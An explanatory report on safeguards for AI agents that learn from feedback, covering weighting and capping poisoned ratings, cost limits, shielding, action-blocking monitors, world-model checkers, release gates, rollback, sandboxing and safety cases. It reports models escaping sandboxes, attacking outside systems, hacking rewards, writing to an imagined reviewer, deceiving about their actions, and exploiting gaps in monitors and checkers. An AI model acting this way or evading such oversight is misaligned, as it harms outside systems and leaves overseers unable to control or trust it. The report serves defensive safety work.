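Here η sets how fast trust changes, and the program then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose eight of ten raters are biased, η is 0.5, and the biased raters miss each verified score by 1 point more than the honest ones. The biased raters' share of the total weight falls from 80% to about 25% after five checks, and to below 3% after ten. The method recovered good behaviour in the grid and two other artificial tests, even though 80% of the raters were biased.

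Of the defences here, only this one can favour an honest minority when most raters are wrong. It requires the honest raters to match the checks better than the biased ones do, which a coordinated group can try to prevent. The biased raters in the grid lost their influence because they also understated the danger of the lava, which the program could verify. If they had rated the lava correctly and lied only about the candy, the checks on lava would have found nothing wrong. Developers therefore need to keep the checks secret and spread them over the topics that matter, including obscure ones.

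The checks can be wrong too. If a majority vote decides the verified answer, a minority that knows better is given less weight, just as it would be under a filter. Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers settled each judgement by a majority of three, but their labels were still valuable. A reward model trained on 94,428 user ratings judged 80.7% of messages correctly, and filtering out unreliable users raised this only to 82.0%. A model trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered user ratings raised this to 89.2%. The crowdworker-trained model had an advantage because crowdworkers also labelled the test messages, but a modest number of careful judgements seems to be more useful than a large number of casual ones.

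### Caps and delays

A cap limits how many ratings from one account can count, in total or per topic. If 100 poisoned ratings are enough for a measurable effect, as in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, a cap of five ratings per topic forces an attacker to use at least 20 accounts. This stops a lone user who repeatedly rates the same falsehood from one account. It does little against 20 people working together, or against one person who can open accounts for free, so its effectiveness depends on how well the company can tell people apart.

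Caps don't single out people who disagree with the majority, but they can still reduce the influence of a minority with special knowledge. If a pharmacist reports 40 wrong dosages under a cap of five, only five of those reports count. The developer could send such reports to a human reviewer, who needs only one good report to correct an error.

A delay between collecting feedback and releasing the retrained model gives a company time to look for sudden bursts of similar ratings and to compare early reactions with later outcomes. BlenderBot 3x came out in June 2023, about seven months after its last training conversations, while Cursor can retrain Composer within hours. A long delay would probably have defeated a one-day campaign like the one against Tay, if someone had checked the data in the meantime. But a patient group can spread its ratings over months and look like ordinary users.

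Delaying training on user feedback also delays the response to honest warnings. If a few users report that a chatbot is giving dangerous advice, but their ratings only enter training months later, everyone else keeps getting the advice until then. A company that delays training therefore needs a faster way to handle urgent complaints, so that staff can withdraw or restrict the model at once.

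## Safeguards on actions and on model updates

Many remedies apply to only one source of learning: domain randomisation to simulators, uncertainty penalties to learned world models, DAgger to demonstrations, and feedback filtering to live users. Safeguards that work for any source limit either what an agent may do or which new versions of it reach users. For example, a company can withdraw a faulty model without knowing where it learned the fault.

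### A limit on average cost

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the training program computes a *cost* c at each step as well as a reward. For the cup robot, scraping a door frame might cost 1 and knocking somebody down the stairs 1,000. Training then looks for the policy that

maximizes J(π) while C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

where d is the highest expected cost the developer will accept. A common method turns this limit into an adjustable penalty. The program trains the policy on r − λc and changes the weight λ after each batch of rollouts:

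new λ = max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − d))

Here η sets how fast λ changes. If the measured cost is above the limit, λ grows and pushes the policy towards caution. If it is below, λ shrinks and the policy can pursue more reward. The developer only has to decide how much scraping of door frames is acceptable, without working out how many deliveries a scraped frame is worth.

However, the limit applies to an average. Ignoring the discount factor, suppose the developer accepts an average cost of 0.1 per day and training can produce either of two policies.

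| Policy | What goes wrong | How often | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | Scrapes a door frame (cost 1) | 1 day in 10 | 0.1 |
| Reckless | Knocks somebody down the stairs (cost 1,000) | 1 day in 10,000 | 0.1 |

Both policies meet the limit, so training will select the reckless one if it delivers cups slightly faster. A fleet of 100,000 such robots would knock about ten people down the stairs every day.

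Rare costs are also hard to measure. Over 1,000 simulated days, the reckless policy has a 90% chance of causing no accident. The measured cost is then zero, so the program reduces λ, and with it the penalty, when it should increase both.

A developer can instead limit the average cost of the worst 1% of days, a measure called *conditional value at risk*. This average is 1 for the clumsy policy and 10 for the reckless one, because the accident happens on one in a hundred of the reckless policy's worst days. A limit of 2 would therefore allow the clumsy policy and rule out the reckless one. But training still has to simulate enough days for the accident to occur, in a simulator that has both stairs and people.

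An average over users can hide harm to a few of them, as with the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained. A separate limit for each group would help, but the developer would have to know which groups to separate.

### Shielding

A cost limit describes the policy that training should produce. During training, the agent still learns about costs by incurring them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not where it could fall down real stairs. *Shielding* can prevent accidents from the start of training by checking each action before the agent takes it. The policy proposes an action, and a checker predicts where it could lead. If the action could lead to danger, or to a situation from which the agent can no longer avoid danger, the checker substitutes a safe action.

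The checker has to look ahead because a robot can't stop instantly. At speed v and with braking deceleration a, it needs a distance of

v² / 2a

A robot moving at 1 metre per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs half a metre to stop. A shield that always starts braking before the robot is within half a metre of the stairs will keep it off them, however badly the policy is trained.

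Suppose the owner waxes the floor, and the robot now brakes only half as hard. It needs a metre to stop, but the shield still allows it to come within half a metre of the stairs at full speed. The robot goes over the edge even though every action passed the check. The guarantee depends on how accurate and complete the checker's model of danger is, including the braking force, the position of the stairs and the list of things to avoid. If that list covers only stairs, the shield won't protect a toddler's fingers in a door.

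The checker can also lose information about where objects are. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot whose internal state no longer includes the position of a hidden obstacle. Its world model predicts a clear path, its planner chooses that path, and a delay in carrying out the action leaves too little time to stop.

A model's value as an evaluator depends on how independent it is of the system it evaluates. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action in 1% of situations, and the evaluator misses 1% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through in one situation in 10,000. But if the policy and the evaluator rely on the same camera and training data, the evaluator may miss half of the policy's dangerous actions, and one gets through in every 200 situations.

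A shield can also affect learning. If the training program credits the policy with the result of the substituted action, the policy may never learn that its proposal was bad. Penalizing the proposal corrects this but also rewards the policy for finding dangerous actions that the checker misses.

### People and models that block actions

A person can check the agent's actions when nobody can write down a model of danger. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry, Stuhlmüller and Evans, 2017) tested this on Atari games. A person watched the agent for four hours and blocked catastrophic actions, such as shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. A classifier trained on the person's decisions, called a *blocker*, then supervised the rest of the training.

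In Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were simple to recognise, the blocker prevented all of them without hindering the agent's learning. An agent trained with penalties but no blocking eventually forgot what to avoid. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the blocker made these deaths rarer but did not eliminate them, because the agent found situations that the blocker misjudged.

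Saunders and colleagues also concluded that their method would need an infeasible amount of human labour in harder environments. The labour depends on how often danger comes up:

hours of watching = (dangerous examples needed / share of steps that are dangerous) × hours per step

Suppose the blocker needs 1,000 dangerous examples and the agent takes ten steps a second. If one step in 10,000 is dangerous, a person has to watch for about 278 hours. If one in a million is dangerous, the time rises to about 27,800 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work.

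People still supervise some robots directly. In 2025, for example, Amin and colleagues had experts take over from the robot. For language-model agents, companies have largely turned to systems that block actions automatically. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier for test environments that detects when a model aggressively probes its surroundings, tries to escape or unexpectedly obtains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

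Anthropic installed a similar classifier in its higher-risk training environments, but modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. The Road Runner agent shows why this is necessary. Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous actions the classifiers catch or how often they block harmless ones, so it is hard to tell how much protection they provide.

OpenAI's monitors cover training, testing and internal use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which is expensive but far more practical than having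 people watch everything.

OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false or pause the activity. Fortune (2026) describes this pause as automatic. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions in that hour, so this monitoring can limit an intrusion but may not prevent it. Blocking each dangerous action before it runs is faster, provided the classifier flags it as dangerous.

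Actions that look harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. An agent might copy customer records into a temporary folder, which is routine, and an hour later create a public link to that folder for a colleague, exposing the records. OpenAI no longer considers checks on single actions sufficient for models that work by themselves for hours or days. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that a robot can likewise take a sequence of steps that are each safe but unsafe as a whole.

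### World models as action checkers

A checker that predicts consequences could catch such combinations before the agent acts. For an agent that types commands into a computer, the checker could be a text-based world model, which reads the session history and a proposed command and predicts what the computer will print. The developers of Qwen-AgentWorld, a model released in June 2026, suggest using it this way.

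*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a world model could wrongly predict that a command is safe. A script cleans up old files in a folder whose location is stored in a variable. This variable normally exists on GitHub's automated build machines, so the world model predicts a harmless cleanup. On the agent's machine the variable doesn't exist, so the path leads to a system directory instead, and the command deletes essential programs.

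To measure how often predictions fail, the team generated 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven known difficulties. They ran the scripts in an isolated test computer with a limit of 30 seconds and compared the results with the predictions of Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model (CWM). The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. A predicted output counted as correct only if it matched exactly. The *exit code* is a number that a program returns when it ends, usually to indicate success or a type of failure.

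| Difficulty | Qwen: exit code | Qwen: output | CWM: exit code | CWM: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in the script | 100 | 96 | 99 | 55 |
| Misleading names or structure | 100 | 91 | 90 | 31 |
| Heavy computation | 72 | 48 | 56 | 31 |
| Differences between software versions | 95 | 41 | 85 | 9 |
| Chance or the timing of processes | 94 | 31 | 92 | 9 |
| Very long output | 87 | 25 | 26 | 16 |
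| Network, devices or clock | 87 | 5 | 93 | 11 |
| All scripts | 91 | 48 | 77 | 23 |

The paper's headline failure rate of up to 95% comes from Qwen's 5% accuracy on scripts that depend on the network, devices or clock. It doesn't mean the model would approve 95% of harmful commands. A prediction that gets the time wrong by one second counts as a failure, although the error is usually harmless. The scripts were also meant to be difficult, so accuracy on ordinary commands should be higher.

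Qwen predicted the exit code correctly for 91% of the 700 scripts and CWM for 77%, but a checker that always predicted success would be right about 87% of the time, because 612 of the scripts ended normally. When a script ended with an error, Qwen was right in 31% of cases and CWM in 8%, although there were only 13 such scripts. When a script ran out of time or memory, the figures were 49% and 1%. Both models were therefore least reliable when something went wrong, which is when a checker is most useful. A correct exit code is also weak evidence of safety, since a command that deletes the wrong files can finish without an error.

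Better training could fix some of these faults. Qwen, for example, already ignored most planted instructions. Other faults are more fundamental. No model can predict which of two processes will finish first if that depends on chance, and no program can work out for every possible script whether it will finish. In longer tests, both models underestimated running times in 95% of cases.

An attacker could exploit these weaknesses with a script that does harm only if its processes finish in an unexpected order. A world model also keeps the session's history, so it might reveal a password that the user has since deleted from the computer. Imgrund and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack, and they knew of no publicly available agent that relied on such a checker, so the danger is mainly a reason to take care when building one. Liu and colleagues call the general problem a *predictive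 safety illusion*, in which a confident but wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look certified.

Imgrund and colleagues recommend treating both the agent and the world model as untrusted. If a command needs the date or random numbers, the developer can obtain them before the prediction, as long as the real command then uses the same values. Comparing several predictions can reveal that the result depends on chance. Hard limits on time and memory work even when every prediction is wrong, although stopping a program halfway can leave the computer in a bad state.

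### Release gates

An agent can pass every check on its actions and still get worse with the next update. Developers therefore run *regression tests* on new versions to check that whatever worked before still works. Jackson and colleagues report that in each five-hour round of Composer's live training, Cursor tests the new version on several suites, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if it finds no significant regressions.

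OpenAI added more human judgement to its release process after the GPT-4o withdrawal in 2025. It said problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a launch even when measured results were good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing, and an early phase in which volunteers could try some models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, separately covers severe risks. It bars the release of a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. AiNews reported that OpenAI was also expanding its automated tests because updates had become more frequent. Capability thresholds and faster tests would not necessarily have prevented the release of a flattering chatbot.

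A five-hour update cycle lets a company replace a faulty version within hours of discovering the fault. But several kinds of harm can get through a quick pre-release check.

Losses too small for tests to detect can add up over many updates. Suppose each new version of Composer is 0.1 points worse than the one before on some measure, and the tests can't reliably detect a difference of less than 1 point. At one release every five hours, Cursor would ship 144 versions in 30 days, and the total loss would be 14.4 points. Comparing each version with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal this decline.

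Detecting rare harm takes many tests. If 3,000 test conversations show no harm, a developer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. In a product with a million conversations a day, a rate just under that would still mean almost 1,000 harmful conversations daily. A gate can run more tests in parallel, but they help only if they include the users and situations in which the harm occurs.

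Extra computing power can't make slow harm appear sooner. An insecure login page may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and a user may take months to become dependent on a chatbot. If a fault takes 30 days to surface, Cursor could release 144 more versions in that time, each trained from an earlier one that may contain the fault. A gate can test for known causes of slow harm, such as missing security checks, but it can't observe the harm itself in five hours. OpenAI's slower process has the same limit, since a few weeks of testing won't reveal harm that takes a year to appear.

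Gates also miss problems that nobody has thought to test for, such as Composer's tendency to avoid risky edits. In an Anthropic experiment on automated safety research, Claude proposed training methods, and the researchers rejected those that damaged a limited set of abilities chosen in advance. Anthropic acknowledges that the accepted methods may have damaged other abilities. Anthropic says its pre-release tests also gave no warning of the severe misalignment behind its security incidents. It has since added a misconfigured security exercise with no permitted solution.

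A gate can work when it measures the right thing and the company is willing to delay a release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive about its actions and more inclined to go ahead without permission. OpenAI also required an alignment evaluation before broader internal use of Astra, which makes sense because an agent can do damage inside the company before it is released.

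### Staged release and rollback

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version to a small share of users first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a fault harms one user in 10,000 each month, and the first stage covers 10,000 users. The chance of seeing at least one case is about 3% if the stage lasts a day and about 63% if it lasts a month. A brief first stage therefore protects most people from obvious faults but does little against faults that take longer to appear.

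The company also has to check more than whether users like an update. The small group that tried the flattering GPT-4o update seemed to like it, so a longer trial judged by the same reactions might only have made OpenAI more confident in it.

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version of a model. Anthropic rolled back its Mythos Preview model during training in February 2026, after it began writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a version saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed the environments where the model had learned it. Without those changes, the model might have learned the same habits again.

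Catching a fault before release is much better than afterwards, because a company can restore an old chatbot in a day but can't take back advice people have already followed or remove insecure code from their projects. To choose which version to restore, it also has to know when the fault began, which is difficult if users reported nothing for months. A company that learns from live users should therefore keep old versions, with records of the data behind each one, for at least as long as its slowest known harms take to appear.

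### Isolating training environments

An agent can cause harm during training if it can reach real systems. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the misbehaviour in their security incidents. An environment can contribute by rewarding reckless behaviour or by failing to contain it.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026. By the end of August it had resumed most reinforcement learning, but some environments still needed manual review or a better classifier. It also moved risky internal security tests to stronger isolation and asked its models to try to break out, so it could fix the weaknesses they found. A review of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox. It did find configuration errors that models had used, but none had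 led to outside systems being compromised.

Anthropic now recommends that outside testers check that a task is solvable, since an agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way out. It also recommends that prompts state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that the agent has no access. An instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake.

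Fixing faulty rewards is just as important. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. Some training runs had also accidentally used the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its real reasoning, making monitoring less reliable.

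To see what happens without such quality control, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments known to be open to cheating. In simulated scenarios, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, misbehaved less. These results are a good reason to repair environments, although another language model simulated all the consequences of the model's actions and Anthropic had selected only flawed environments.

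OpenAI's experience shows that isolating agents is hard. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it tightened network restrictions and paused some training. On 20 September, a model in training still got limited internet access by exploiting a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can stop further model output within 35 seconds of an order, but a person or another system has to give that order.

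OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that sandboxes alone can't contain highly capable models. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, behind several layers of isolation, and has its strongest models test those layers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

The drawback of this isolation is that an agent trained without the live internet will first encounter it in use. A product that learns from its users also can't be isolated this way. Composer's live training takes place in customers' real projects, so its only safeguards are limits on the agent's actions and checks on its updates.

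### Safety cases for training runs

No single layer has proved reliable, so developers need a way to judge whether the layers together are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

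In a safety case for a training run, a company might claim that continuing the run will not harm anyone outside the company. It could support this with three further claims, that the model can't reach outside systems, that monitors would detect an attempt, and that staff could stop the run in time. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, OpenAI's 35-second control supports the claim that staff could stop the run in time, but not the claim that monitors would detect an attempt. Separating the claims makes it easier to see which ones lack evidence.

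On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doesn't yet know how to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Models can behave in new ways as they become more capable, so evidence about one model may not hold for the next.

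The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the proposed measures. Developers would review training data by hand and with AI agents, penalize attempts to exploit the environment, and track whether models recognize when they are being tested. Automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning. Developers would also keep records that nobody can alter, and a monitor could automatically pause a run. The proposals cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

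Senior leaders would have to approve a run, and staff could record dissent. The blogger thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that completing every item would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, because a list of known risks can omit the one that matters. He would also like the board and technical staff to be able to veto a run, and an attempted breach to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Counting blocked attempts seems right, since they show, before any breach succeeds, that a model will try to cross a boundary.

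The larger policy question is who decides whether the argument is good enough. According to OpenAI's November description, its internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A developer that writes and approves its own case has a commercial reason to accept weak evidence. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's 30 November proposal would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems, starting with their ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

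Nobody could write and review a full safety case for each version of a product that retrains every five hours. The case would have to cover the whole retraining process: which reactions count as rewards, how far an update may change the model, what the gate tests, and when releases stop. The developer would have to reexamine the case whenever monitoring revealed a fault that the gate had missed.

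The table sets out the main safeguards, the failure each addresses, and the evidence for it.

| Safeguard | Failure addressed | Evidence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained learning | Harm that the reward ignores | Keeps average cost below a limit if the costs are measured correctly | Allows rare disasters, and the agent incurs costs while learning |
| Shielding | Dangerous actions, even by an untrained policy | Holds by construction if the model of danger is correct | Fails on a waxed floor, a hidden obstacle or an unlisted danger |
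| Human blocking | Catastrophes during learning | Prevented all catastrophes in two Atari games | Failed in Road Runner; labour rises as danger becomes rarer |
| Automated monitoring | Escapes and unauthorised actions | In use at Anthropic and OpenAI, but without published detection rates in Anthropic's account | Can react too late or miss harm spread over several actions |
| World model as checker | Unexpected effects of commands | Imgrund and colleagues found 91% and 77% of exit codes correct on difficult scripts | Exact output wrong in up to 95% of cases in one category; poor at predicting failures |
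| Release gate | Updates that make a model worse | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests | Misses slow harm, small cumulative losses and anything untested |
| Staged release and rollback | Faults that pass the gate | Anthropic undid three days of training; OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day | Cannot undo harm already done |
| Isolated training | Harm to outside systems during training | Anthropic found no escapes from its own sandbox in the tests it reviewed | A model in training at OpenAI got out in September 2026; unavailable for live learning |
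| Safety case for training | Continuing a run without adequate evidence | Established in other industries; OpenAI has begun to introduce it | The developer judges its own argument, and unknown risks can be missing |
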